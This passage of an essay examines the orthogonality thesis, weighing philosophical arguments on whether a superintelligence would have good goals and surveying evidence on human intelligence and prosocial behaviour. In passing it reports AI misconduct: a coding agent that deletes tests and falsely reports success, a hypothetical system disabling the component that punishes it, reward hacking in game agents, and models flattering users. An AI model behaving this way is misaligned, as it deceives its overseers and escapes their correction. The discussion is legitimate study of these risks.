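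Armstrong then widens the range of possible goals by considering things people do only as a means to something else. A man with a gun to his head will work hard at almost anything his captor demands, and the gun does not change how intelligent he is. Armstrong proposes building both roles into one machine. A simple component would measure progress towards a goal, such as making paperclips, and punish the thinking part of the system whenever progress stalled. It is debatable whether this machine would want paperclips or only want to avoid punishment, but it could be dangerous either way. The thinking part might also look for ways to disable the part that punishes it.

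The last step extends the claim to superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly everything. People would have to reach it through some process, such as a series of machines that each design a better one, and that process might rule out some goals. This could happen through what Armstrong calls "incompleteness", where no superintelligence that humans design could have certain large categories of goals, or "convergence", where all of them would end up with one of a few sets of goals, such as those of the correct morality.

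He thinks convergence very unlikely. A designer who wanted paperclips and knew of the danger would try to stop the machine's goals from drifting, so convergence requires every such attempt to fail. He also quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. He acknowledges that his case against incompleteness is weaker, and he does not claim to have proved the thesis for machines that people could build.

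One of Armstrong's arguments concerns an "oracle", a superintelligent system that only answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. If humans could build one, they could connect it to a modest AI whose goal was to make paperclips. The modest AI would use the oracle to predict the result of each possible action, then choose the one that led to the most paperclips. Together the two would act as a superintelligence with that goal. Armstrong concludes that anyone who denies the thesis must also deny that humans could build an oracle.

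Ray, the pension fraudster, could do something similar by hiring a brilliant actuary who answered every question truthfully and never asked what the answers were for. The firm would become cleverer but no kinder. The argument works only if the actuary doesn't care how the answers are used. Someone who believes that great predictive skill always comes with some concern for how it is used would expect a superintelligent oracle to refuse some questions, and so would reject Armstrong's starting point.

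### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis for instrumental intelligence. They object to its role in the standard argument that AI might cause human extinction, which they reconstruct as follows:

- Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
- Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
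- So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the premise about control, it means having a mind like ours with greater ability in every respect, while in the premise about goals it means skill at reaching a given goal. They call the first kind "general intelligence", meaning the whole range of human thinking. "All-round intelligence" is a safer name here, because "general intelligence" can also mean the common factor behind test scores.

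If "intelligence" means all-round intelligence in both premises, the argument concerns a mind that far exceeds ours in every respect. People can reflect on their goals, sometimes on ethical grounds, and change them. Such a mind should be able to do this too, so Müller and Cannon see no reason to think it would keep whatever goal it started with.

Suppose instead that "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence in both. Chess and Go programs that far outplay any human already have a great deal of it within their games, and they threaten nobody because they deal only with the board. In the stories that worry people, a chess program calculates that it could win more games if it had more electricity, or if its opponents were dead. To reach that conclusion, it has to stop treating chess as the whole problem and take the wider world into account. Müller and Cannon compare this to the difference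 between a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out an order, and a general, who must keep deciding what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war.

Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program and list thoughts it might have. People who fear AI expect it to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to expect the first kind of thought and rule out the second. They ask why a machine that can think so far beyond the game would stop before questioning its goal.

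Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He finds it hard to name any part of intelligence, including the ability to reflect on goals, that could not serve some goal. A superintelligence would have that ability and might sometimes use it, but he expects that doing so would rarely change its final goal.

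His reason is that an agent needs a standard to compare goals. If the paperclip maximiser asks whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it will judge by the number of paperclips, because it still has its old goal, and switching would usually mean fewer of them. There are exceptions, such as when a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip in sight unless the maximiser takes up ecosystem preservation, and offers to maintain 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The maximiser would then rewrite its own goal because doing so would mean more paperclips.

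This also gives Häggström an answer about the Go program's thoughts. The program could consider the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. But if "utility" means games won, the claim is false, and greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept false claims. An intelligent agent can't conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, and nobody counts this as a gap in its abilities. If "utility" means pleasure minus suffering across the world, the program could recognize that the claim is true without caring.

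Häggström's reply deals with the charge of ambiguity. Ray can think about his next customer, then about how auditors work, then about next year's elections, without asking whether he should be selling worthless pensions. He widens his view whenever doing so might make him money, so where he stops is not arbitrary.

But the reply assumes that the agent has one fixed final goal and decides everything by it, including whether to keep that goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent machine couldn't rise above its interest in paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. He later conceded that this answer is a little circular, since it takes for granted that such stable final goals are possible.

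People don't seem to be built like this, and Häggström doubts whether they have final goals at all. Ray wants money, but he also wants his children's respect, and weighing one against the other might lead him to give up fraud without any standard from outside his own concerns. So reflection could greatly change a mind with many goals. Where it ended up would still depend partly on where it began, and a mind that cared about no one would have nothing like Ray's wish for his children's respect to appeal to.

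Following a suggestion by Armstrong, Häggström describes a range of possibilities. Reflection might lead every superintelligence to the same goal, leave nearly every starting goal in place, or lead to an intermediate number of goals. In the last case, developers would need to know which starting points led to the good ones.

### Whether a superintelligence would have to be moral

Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* examines two arguments that a superintelligence would be moral. One is that moral reasoning and other reasoning depend on each other. A mind that surpassed us in every other kind of thinking should therefore surpass us in ethics and see that making paperclips is not worth the lives of everyone on Earth. Dung quotes the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may have a common root,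 so that removing moral responsiveness would seriously damage general intelligence. If so, an immoral superintelligence would be unlikely but not impossible.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that the professors who became Nazis were mostly second-rate and resented first-rate colleagues such as the physicist Max Planck, who despised Hitler's ideology. He names the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as two of the few exceptions. In a short summary of *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung adds that most outstanding researchers soon left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler, unlike much of the population.

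This is weak evidence even of a correlation. Neither writer counts how many scientists took each side. Armstrong's list of scientists who did evil things includes the mathematician Oswald Teichmüller and the physicist Philipp Lenard. Both were committed Nazis and first-rate scientists. Lenard had won a Nobel Prize, and mathematicians still use Teichmüller's ideas. Many of those who left were Jewish or had Jewish spouses, and the regime had driven them from their posts, so they had reasons to oppose it unrelated to intelligence. Famous scientists could also find work abroad more easily than shopkeepers could. A fairer test would compare more and less able German scientists whom the regime did not persecute and who had similar chances to leave.

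If a fair test found a correlation, it would count against the claim that intelligence and goals are unrelated in people, but it would not show that a brilliant mind with terrible goals is impossible. Aaronson accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, but he thinks that separating intelligence from goals so completely would take some effort. He jokes that he believes at most in a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". His wider reason is that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to reach them, for instance by helping to end slavery. That may be right, but education may have worked by extending sympathies that people already had, which it could not do for a mind that had none.

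Dung answers the argument from moral reasoning by saying that the orthogonality thesis concerns goals, not moral reasoning. He allows that a superintelligence might understand morality well enough to write the best ethics papers in the world, but argues that it might still not care what it morally ought to do. It could reconsider its goals, but it would usually have no motive to change them, just as wanting a football team to win gives someone no reason to start supporting the other side.

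People revise their goals, so Dung needs to explain why a superintelligence would not. He suggests comparing its final goal to a basic drive, such as the need for food or air, which people do not revise. This comparison is not very convincing, because hunger strikers act against such a drive for moral reasons, even though they still feel hungry. He also suggests that humans and machines may be different. Training fixes what many AI systems pursue through a process separate from their reasoning, and this may not be true of people.

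His answer succeeds against anyone who infers good goals from good moral reasoning. It is weaker against Railton's suggestion if responding to moral considerations includes being moved by them, because the motive would then grow with the ability. According to Dung, a critic would have to show that a mind can't have or learn certain abilities without particular final goals.

The other argument comes from metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether any are true. It combines three views: there are objective moral truths (moral realism), we can know them, and judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it (moral internalism). If all three are correct, a superintelligence would know the moral truths and have some motivation to act on them. Häggström calls a similar combination, in which the motivation is strong enough to compel action, the "Moral Realism Tall Order".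 He is sceptical of it, but he accepts that, if true, it would defeat most of his reply to Müller and Cannon. He also points out that humans might not be safe even then, because the true morality could favour replacing them with something happier.

Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards realism and 41% towards internalism. From these figures alone, the share holding both views could be anywhere from about 7% to 41%. It is probably not near the top of that range, because Dung notes that realists seem more likely than others to reject internalism.

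Many internalists hold weaker versions of the view. Some say only that a moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. Others say that stronger motives can outweigh the moral one.

Dung thinks the argument fails even if the strongest form of internalism is true, because that view is about what counts as a moral judgement. Strong internalists deny that the indifferent amoralist sincerely judges anything to be wrong, but they accept that such a person could exist, and could even teach moral philosophy and give sound ethical advice. If a machine announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, these internalists would deny that it had made a genuine moral judgement, but that would not make the machine any less dangerous.

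To predict people, a machine needs to know what they believe about right and wrong, but it doesn't need to know whether they are correct. An atheist can predict quite well which neighbours will be in church on Sunday. So even if a machine could not outwit people without understanding their morals, that understanding need not change it. For internalism to guarantee good conduct, high intelligence would have to require making genuine moral judgements. Internalism does not include that claim, so the argument from metaethics relies on a link between intelligence and moral motivation of the kind Railton suggests.

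### Intelligence that already contains values

Some writers reject the division between intelligence and goals. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden". Living things have to stay alive, and natural selection has given them many internal mechanisms that favour what helps them and reject what harms them. An animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. The bitterness is both a valuation (this is bad) and a prediction (this will make you ill). Sight likewise picks out mainly dangers and opportunities.

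Heylighen thinks that any mind in the real world needs filters of this kind, because there is too much to consider. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, so a game of about 60 turns has 30<sup>60</sup>, or roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, possible sequences. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10<sup>2000</sup> forms. No computer could check them all, and the real world has no fixed list of moves. This is a version of the frame problem in AI research. According to Heylighen, a machine that judged everything by one goal, such as making paperclips, would be overwhelmed by possibilities and never become dangerous.

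This shows that an intelligent agent can't check every option, but not that it needs more than one final goal. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess and Go, learned which positions were worth pursuing by playing against itself, and it was trained only to win. Its learned evaluation of positions is a filter of the kind Heylighen describes, and it serves a single goal. Games are much simpler than the world, so the example doesn't settle what would happen outside them.

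Even if Heylighen is right that intelligence requires values, the values used to judge what is relevant need not be good ones. Ray notices within a minute that a customer is lonely, because loneliness matters to his sales. Values shape what he notices as much as they do for a nurse, but his values are bad. Heylighen himself holds that natural selection promotes selfishness and a drive for dominance.

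In *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022) come closer to that conclusion. They define stress as the gap between an agent's current state and its optimal one, care as concern for relieving stress, and intelligence as how capable an agent is of finding and seeking that relief. They then compare agents by the size, in space and time, of the largest goals each can pursue, and call this boundary a cognitive light cone. A bacterium works to control the sugar around it over a short time. A dog has wider concerns, but probably cannot care about what will happen 100 miles away in two months. A human can care about events after their own death.

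On this view, an agent that begins to treat others' stress as its own concern has enlarged its boundary and so become more intelligent. Doctor and colleagues suggest that the agent need only turn the sensors that monitor its own states outwards to monitor the states of others. They recommend the Buddhist bodhisattva vow, to seek awakening for the benefit of all beings, as a design principle for AI.

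Their proposal identifies something that helping requires, since nobody can relieve suffering they cannot detect. But care, as they define it, need not be kind. A machine that wanted to fill the galaxy with paperclips would have an enormous light cone, and a dictator planning a thousand-year empire has a larger one than a nurse concerned with her ward. Attention to others' distress also need not aim at relieving it, since a torturer has to track his victim's pain as closely as a doctor tracks a patient's.

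Large goals also don't guarantee skill. Joan, the food bank volunteer, could take the bodhisattva's vow and still double-book the van. Doctor and colleagues might answer that wanting to help everyone would motivate her to learn how. This is a plausible claim about motivation, but an ambitious fraudster is similarly motivated to learn how to commit fraud.

In *Architectural Wisdom*, Chang (2026) defends the opposite view, that intelligence is the ability to pursue a goal and wisdom is the ability to judge whether to pursue it at all. Chang describes a coding agent that, when told to clean up a software repository, deletes the tests, removes inconvenient files and reports success. He proposes a separate layer of an AI system that would check, before the system acted, how far ahead it had considered the consequences, whose interests it had considered, and what it could not undo.

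Chang takes seriously the objection that wisdom is only more intelligence, because a smart enough agent would consider whatever a wise one would. One of his replies is that intelligence and final goals are independent, as Bostrom argued, so intelligence cannot imply wisdom. This will not persuade objectors, since it assumes what they deny. His example of the coding agent also does little to answer the objection, because the user presumably wanted software that worked, and a smarter agent would have known that.

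Two of Chang's three checks, a long horizon and caution about irreversible losses, help with almost any goal, and a paperclip maximiser would need both. The third, counting the interests of people who can neither help nor hinder the plan, would not help it make paperclips, so Chang's case for a separate layer is strongest for this check. He also points out that language models have kept flattering users even as their abilities have grown, which suggests that more ability does not remove such faults by itself. But he admits that the boundary between wisdom and intelligence is not sharp, and that a system trained on human deliberation may pick up habits that look wise.

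### From evolved minds to built ones

All the highly intelligent creatures we know of are products of evolution, and most of the evidence about how intelligence relates to concern for others comes from them. Bostrom thinks this misleads us about artificial minds. An intelligent alien would also have evolved, so it would probably care about food, injury and perhaps its offspring, and it might be loyal to its group if it lived in one, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these things.

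Whether findings about evolved minds apply to artificial ones depends on why intelligence and values go together in evolved minds. If apes and humans combine intelligence with concern for others because life in groups rewarded both, a machine might be intelligent without that concern, just as aeroplanes fly without the feathers that all flying birds have. But if solving hard problems in an open world requires such concern, a machine that solves them would need it too, just as birds and aeroplanes both need lift.

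Doctor and colleagues intend their account of care to apply to both evolved and engineered agents. Heylighen thinks that any intelligence needs relevance filters, but that AI systems have no drive to survive or dominate, because nothing selected them for it. He argues that language models nevertheless take on human values from the text they learn from. He says a model asked how to make as many paperclips as possible would never propose using human flesh, because nothing in human writing makes that a plausible suggestion.

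If this is right, language models inherit the connection between intelligence and values from people, and AI built by another method might not have it. It is also unclear how much the models inherit. Human writing contains fraud, propaganda and crime novels as well as kindness, and a system that predicts all of it well must be able to write like a swindler as well as an honest adviser. This gives it a good deal of moral understanding, but does not show which of the two it will act like. Researchers can test the connection by changing a trained model's values and checking whether its abilities suffer.

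Dung sees some evidence that intelligence and goals are independent in reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system by rewarding some of its behaviour. He says developers can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward. Some systems trained on video games have learned to score points indefinitely by skilfully moving in circles instead of finishing the game. Dung leaves open whether a wide variety of rewards could also produce the ability to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks. If only some rewards could, high general ability would place some limits on a system's goals.

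## Intelligence, moral reasoning and generosity across people

Intelligent people might be kinder than others on average, even if high intelligence could serve any goal. Some psychologists have tried to measure social or moral ability as a separate kind of intelligence. Others have checked whether people who score well on ordinary intelligence tests also reason better about morals, give more away or exploit others less.

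### The search for a moral intelligence

In 1920 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed that people have a social intelligence, separate from their skill with ideas and their skill with machines. He meant the ability to understand and manage other people and to act wisely towards them. For example, he said that a factory's best mechanic might fail as a foreman. Ray, the pension fraudster, understands and manages his customers, but Aristotle and Hume would disagree about whether he acts wisely towards them.

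Psychologists soon wrote tests of social intelligence. In one from George Washington University, people had to choose the best response to a social situation, recognise the mood behind a remark, and remember names and faces. In 1937 Thorndike's son Robert and his colleague Saul Stein reviewed the results and doubted that the test measured much beyond skill with words.

Researchers can check such doubts with factor analysis, which looks for patterns in the correlations between tests. Suppose that two tests of moral judgement each correlate at 0.6 with general intelligence. If nothing else connected them, they would correlate with each other at 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, and there would be no need to suppose a separate moral ability. If they correlate at 0.55 instead, they share something besides general intelligence, and the correlation between them would be about 0.3 even among people of equal general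 intelligence.

That extra factor might still not be moral. If both tests use written stories with a choice of answers, people who are good at guessing what the test-writer wants will do well on both. Researchers would need to show that scores still went together across moral tests in very different formats, such as a written dilemma, a filmed quarrel and a conversation with an upset stranger. A factor that passed this check could be a distinct ability and still correlate with general intelligence, as vocabulary does. But it would still be an ability, and Ray might have more of it than most people.

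Howard Gardner, the psychologist who argued in the 1980s that people have several intelligences, later considered adding a moral one and decided against it. He thought people could use any intelligence for good or ill. The poet Goethe and the Nazi propagandist Goebbels were both masters of German. In his view, calling someone moral describes that person's character and what they have chosen to do with their abilities. This is a sensible way to use the word "intelligence", but like Bostrom's, it is a choice of definition and doesn't show how often intelligence and moral character go together.

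Other writers have kept the term "moral intelligence". Fair and Fasko describe an account in which it is based on emotion and develops through early experience with caregivers. On this account, moral intelligence depends partly on what a person cares about, which a test with right answers could hardly measure.

### Intelligence and tests of moral reasoning

Research on intelligence and moral development is thin for such an old question. Fair and Fasko report that results are contradictory, that children have been studied more than adults, and that many studies used poor methods. Their history begins with Wiggam, a writer who claimed in 1941 that science had shown that moral character rises with intelligence. He relied on the psychologist Lewis Terman's research, in which children with IQs of 140 or more did well on tests of honesty and self-control, but he did not say what those tests were.

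Wiggam also described a study of more than 10,000 pupils aged 8 to 16, in which the more intelligent ones lied, cheated and stole less. If some of the dishonesty concerned schoolwork, the result may partly reflect weaker temptation, because a clever pupil has less reason to cheat on a test he can pass without cheating. Wiggam himself thought brilliant children behave well because they see that it benefits them, which would make their honesty a product of instrumental intelligence.

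In a study from about 15 years later, bright children gave more mature answers than average ones on two of four aspects of moral judgement, including the meaning of rules. But older children of average intelligence did better on those two aspects than younger bright ones, so being a few years older apparently helped more than having a high IQ.

Later researchers often used the Defining Issues Test, a multiple-choice test based on Kohlberg's interviews. It presents moral dilemmas and asks people to rate and rank considerations by importance. Several studies found that gifted adolescents did unusually well on this or similar tests, and in one study, high-school pupils scored nearly as well as college students. There are two reasons to be wary of these results.

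One problem with the test is that people have to understand its abstract statements before they can rank them. Beißert and Hasselhorn (2016), in *Individual Differences in Moral Development*, cite critics who think the test in effect measures verbal ability. If the critics are right, a correlation between its scores and intelligence shows little more than that two intelligence tests agree. The test's dilemmas also set one moral principle against another, whereas a child's usual problem is wanting something he knows he shouldn't take.

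The other is how the pupils were chosen. Many of these studies took their gifted group from summer camps and special programmes without testing anyone's intelligence. Teachers usually nominate children for such programmes, and they are influenced by a child's family background and effort. If many teachers choose a considerate pupil over an equally clever bully, the children in the programme will be both cleverer and nicer than their classmates, even if cleverness and niceness are unrelated in the school as a whole.

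In *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents*, Tourreix, Besançon and Gonthier (2023) found no universal criterion for giftedness. Some researchers use an IQ of 130 or more, some use school performance, and others combine intelligence with creativity or leadership. Across 240 articles on matters such as anxiety and mood, Tourreix and colleagues found no stable profile that set gifted children apart.

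Beißert and Hasselhorn tried to avoid these problems. They interviewed 129 German children, aged from six years four months to eight years ten months, and gave them all an intelligence test that used shapes instead of words. About half came from programmes for gifted children and had an average IQ of 122, compared with 112 for the rest. The two groups' scores overlapped a good deal, so the label "gifted" was at best a rough indicator of IQ.

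Each child heard four illustrated stories, in which someone refuses to share with a needy child, steals another child's sweets, hides someone's property, or picks on someone. The interviewer asked whether the act was okay and why, then how the child would feel after doing the same thing and why.

All 129 children said that all four acts were wrong. Yet about one in eight expected to feel good after stealing the sweets, and one in four after hiding someone's things. This suggests that moral understanding can develop before moral motivation.

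Beißert and Hasselhorn found that intelligence predicted neither children's moral motivation nor their moral reasoning. The score for moral motivation was highest for children who would feel bad for a moral reason, such as the victim's sadness, and lower for those who would only fear punishment. Intelligence had a correlation of 0.04 with this score and −0.03 with a similar score for guilt. Its correlation with the tendency to give moral reasons for calling an act wrong ranged from −0.12 to 0.10, depending on the story.

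With so few children, a measured correlation of 0.04 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.14 to 0.21. The children's IQs also varied less than those of children in general, which tends to shrink correlations. The study is therefore good evidence against a strong link at this age but not against a weak one. Fair and Fasko object that puzzles about shapes cover only part of intelligence, and Beißert and Hasselhorn themselves suggest that verbal ability may matter more. They also suggest that a child may need a minimum level of intelligence to handle such situations, and that intelligence beyond that level makes no difference. This would fit the stories, because every child already knew the rules in them and it takes little intelligence to see that stealing sweets is wrong. More intelligent adolescents may still be better at arguing about rival principles.

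### A million Swedish conscripts

Better evidence about conduct comes from Sweden, where the state recorded the intelligence and some of the good deeds of nearly a whole generation of men. *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* (Elinder and Erixson, 2025) combines these records for 1.2 million people.

Between 1969 and 1997, Sweden required almost all young men to enlist for military service at 18 or 19. They took a test of logical, verbal, spatial and technical ability, and had a reason to try hard because a high score led to a more attractive posting. Decades later, the economists looked at three kinds of behaviour:

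- **Charitable giving:** whether the tax agency had recorded at least one gift of 200 kronor (about $20) or more between 2012 and 2015.
- **Voting:** whether the man had voted in the 2009 election to the European Parliament.
- **Eco-friendly cars:** whether anyone in his household had owned a car that ran on electricity, ethanol, natural gas or biodiesel between 2007 and 2015.

All three became more common with every step up in test score. Men with the top score were more than five times as likely to give to charity as men with the lowest, and more than three times as likely to vote. The table gives the working paper's estimates, along with shares and correlations calculated from them.

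| Behaviour | Share of men, roughly | Increase per standard deviation of ability | Relative increase | Correlation with ability | Relative increase within twin pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving to charity | 17% | 7.1 percentage points | 41% | 0.19 | 26% |
| Voting | 43% | 12.8 percentage points | 30% | 0.26 | 11% |
| Eco-friendly car | 12% | 1.7 percentage points | 14% | 0.05 | 13% |

The share of men who gave to charity rose from roughly 17% to 24%, a relative increase of 41%. The correlation is the absolute increase in the share divided by the standard deviation of the behaviour. For a yes-or-no outcome with a share p, that standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the correlation for giving is 0.071 divided by 0.38, or 0.19. On a straight-line estimate, only about 31% of men two standard deviations above average in ability made a recorded gift.

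The published figures are almost the same, at 40%, 31% and 14%, according to Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society*. The roughly 3,000 women in the data, who had volunteered for service, showed similar results for giving and voting, but for cars the link with ability was too weak to distinguish from chance.

A clever man may give to charity because he grew up in a prosperous family that gave to charity. To check this, Elinder and Erixson compared male twins. If family background fully explained the link between intelligence and giving, the twin with the higher test score would be no more likely to give than his brother. The working paper covers 5,890 pairs, and in 70% of them the brothers' scores differed by at least one step on a nine-step scale.

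The higher-scoring twins gave and voted more, but the link was weaker than among men in general. With a measure of personality also held constant, the difference in giving per standard deviation of ability fell from 7.6 percentage points in the simple comparison among the twins to 4.7, and the difference in voting fell from 12.9 points to 4.8. Shared background and personality seem to account for over a third of the link with giving and nearly two-thirds of the link with voting.

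The result for cars is less secure. In the working paper, it only just reached statistical significance. Petrova (2026), in *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving*, reports that the published version uses 5,786 pairs and finds no significant link with cars within pairs. The link with giving and voting remained.

Comparing twins is a good but imperfect method. Elinder and Erixson identified twins from birth records, which did not separate identical from fraternal twins, and fraternal twins share only about half of the genes that vary between people. A childhood illness or head injury might also have affected both one brother's test score and his later conduct. The economists acknowledge that such factors may remain. Errors in the test scores usually have the opposite effect, making differences between twins look less important, but correcting for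 them hardly changed the results.

A bigger limitation is that the records may measure prosocial behaviour poorly. Elinder and Erixson don't regard any of the three behaviours as solely, or even mainly, prosocial. A man may vote to lower his own taxes, or buy an electric car because he likes electric cars. The records also omit small and anonymous gifts, volunteering, and help to neighbours, so Joan, the food bank volunteer, might appear to have given nothing. If less intelligent people help more in unrecorded ways, the link between intelligence and prosocial behaviour as a whole is weaker than these figures suggest.

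A small survey gives some evidence about motives. Among 581 of the men, those with test scores one standard deviation higher rated themselves 0.15 standard deviations higher on altruism. This agrees with the other results, though people who call themselves altruistic may only think well of themselves. The economists could not check the men's answers against their donations because the terms of the survey did not allow it.

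### Giving in one-shot games

Laboratory games measure giving more directly, but the results are mixed. Elinder and Erixson list four earlier experiments in which more intelligent players were less generous or cooperative, two that found no relation, and three in which they were more generous. One of the first four, by Satoshi Kanazawa and Linus Fontaine, found that more intelligent players were more likely to defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players do best as a pair if both cooperate, but each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does.

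Some of this disagreement is probably due to chance. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020), in *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, combined 770 studies of personality and behaviour in economic games. Across 51 traits, correlations with behaviour ranged only from −0.18 to 0.26, and even traits that concern the treatment of others were weak predictors. People's behaviour in one game correlates at about 0.40 with their behaviour in another, so a single game is a poor guide to how generous they are in general.

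As a rough example, suppose that intelligence correlates at 0.15 with a general tendency to be generous, and that each game reflects this tendency equally well. If two games correlate at 0.40 only because they share this tendency, each must correlate with it at √0.40, or about 0.63. The expected correlation between intelligence and giving in one game is then 0.15 × 0.63, which is just under 0.1. An experiment with 100 players could easily find a correlation anywhere from −0.10 to 0.29. Researchers would need nearly 900 players to have a good chance of detecting the link.

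The games may also differ from ordinary life. Generosity earns nothing back in a one-shot game with an anonymous partner, unlike in a repeated game, and an intelligent player may see this sooner. Some theorists have suggested that people give in such games by mistake, because they misjudge what it costs them. If that were the main reason for giving, intelligent players would give less. This explanation would not account for intelligent Swedes giving more to charity, unless giving served some interest of theirs.

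The link between intelligence and prosocial behavior may also depend on how difficult the task is. In *Intelligence and Prosocial Behavior* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2012), children played four games, and the smarter ones were more prosocial in the complicated tasks but not in the simple ones. This suggests that some of the advantage lies in working out how to help. Seeing how a contribution to a group will benefit everyone takes more skill than handing over half of one's sweets.

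### Are manipulative people cleverer?

Someone may give little without wanting to exploit anyone. To study people who do want to exploit others, psychologists use questionnaires that measure three traits called the dark triad. Narcissism involves grandiosity and a sense of entitlement, Machiavellianism is cold manipulation, and psychopathy combines callousness with impulsiveness.

These traits could plausibly correlate with intelligence in either direction. On the "evil genius" hypothesis, they should be more common among intelligent people, who can exploit others and escape the consequences. On the "compensatory" hypothesis, they should be more common among less intelligent people, because those who cannot succeed by ability turn to manipulation instead.

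*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) combined 48 samples, with 10,313 people in total, and found support for neither. The average correlations with general intelligence ranged from −0.05 to 0.03. A larger analysis of 143 studies, *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022), found much the same. Its correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.08, according to Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes psychological research and online tests. In Clearer Thinking's own sample of 701 people, those with higher IQs were somewhat less narcissistic (−0.20) and less sadistic (−0.24), but no less Machiavellian (−0.02).

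Correlations may differ between groups even when the average is near zero. O'Boyle and colleagues found that Machiavellianism had a slight positive correlation with intelligence among students (0.08) and a slight negative one among other adults (−0.04). They suspect that the link could be strong in occupations that reward skill with people, but they had no data to test this.

The type of intelligence may matter as well. *Intelligence-Personality Relations* (Stanek and Ones, 2023) reports that Machiavellianism has a correlation of 0.01 with general ability but 0.20 with fluid ability (skill at solving unfamiliar problems), though the second figure comes from only three samples. *Grandiose narcissism associates with higher cognitive performance under stress* (Stefanova, Scheepers and colleagues, 2024) cites a study that also found such a link and attributed it to the tactical and analytical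 skills that go with Machiavellianism. If the link is real, it involves the scheming part of Machiavellianism more than the callous part.

All this evidence could miss people like Ray. The questionnaires mostly ask people to describe themselves, and a clever manipulator has good reason to lie and can do it well, which could hide a positive correlation. O'Boyle and colleagues also left out prisoners and psychiatric patients, so their result describes the general population and not its most harmful members. Crime records, in contrast, miss people who are clever enough not to get caught.

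Stanek and Ones also found that compassion correlated with general ability at 0.26 after correction for measurement error, across 17 samples totalling 357,568 people. That would be a substantial correlation for this field, but most of the people probably came from one source, which seems to be Project Talent, a very large survey of American high-school students that began in 1960. In *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent*, Stanek and Ones note that some results changed without that survey, and tended to be weaker.

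Their other results give little reason to think that clever people are more compassionate. Compassion correlated with fluid ability at −0.07. Agreeableness, the broad trait that includes compassion, correlated with general ability at −0.01 across 375 samples. The correlation was 0.00 for cooperation and 0.02 for nurturance. It would be odd if intelligence made people considerably more compassionate but no more nurturing or cooperative, so the scale behind the high figure most likely measures something besides compassion.

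### Why clever people might give more

If clever people are not much more compassionate, something else may explain why they give and vote more. Elinder and Erixson review several theories, some of which they can test with their data.

One possible explanation for a link between intelligence and generosity is that intelligent people understand other people's needs better. The philosopher Peter Singer has made the related suggestion that the capacity for ethical reasoning arose as a side effect of high intelligence. *Smarter individuals engage in more prosocial behavior in daily life, study finds* (Tyshko, 2020) describes research in which more intelligent people reported more prosocial behaviour, apparently because they had more empathy and a more developed moral identity, meaning that being moral mattered more to how they saw themselves. But people's accounts of their own kindness are weak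 evidence, and moral identity is a motive, not a form of understanding. The most intelligent people also do not, on average, score low on the dark triad, as they should if understanding others were enough to make people kind.

Another theory is that giving money away is a smaller sacrifice for clever people, because they can easily earn it back. If so, the link between intelligence and giving should be weaker among men with equal incomes. Elinder and Erixson held income, education, marriage and parenthood constant within twin pairs, and the estimates for giving and voting barely changed. Uppsala University reports that in the published version, education played an important part in the link, but income still did not explain it. This result is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the theory, although current income is an imperfect measure of how easily a man could replace his money,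 which also depends on his savings and prospects.

Giving might instead take less effort for more intelligent people. Someone who reads quickly and follows politics easily can choose a party or a charity in an evening, a choice that others find a chore. This would help to explain the results for voting, which takes time and attention but no money, and it fits Han and colleagues' finding about complicated tasks. On this explanation, intelligence would make good deeds easier without making people care more.

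According to the signalling theory, people give to show others that they can afford to. A signal works only if someone sees it, so the link with intelligence should be strongest for the most visible behaviour. In Sweden the link was weakest for cars, the most visible of the three behaviours, and much stronger for donations, which a man can keep private. This counts against signalling as the main explanation, though people do talk about their donations, and a man's choice of car also depends on how far he has to drive and where he can refuel.

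Upbringing clearly explains part of the correlation, since the links with giving and voting shrank so much among twins. *Learning to give* (2026) reports that both genes and shared upbringing contribute to the related link between education and prosocial behaviour. But upbringing may have made the clever men clever and kind through different processes. For example, parents who read to their children may also take them along to vote.

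Elinder and Erixson conclude that there may be a direct link between intelligence and prosocial behaviour, because the link remains after they control for the other explanations they could measure. But the remaining link could still be indirect, since they had no data on empathy, social cognition or the effort of choosing a charity, any of which could explain it.

### What a modest correlation implies

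None of this bears on whether intelligence and morality are different concepts, since even a perfect correlation would not make them the same one.

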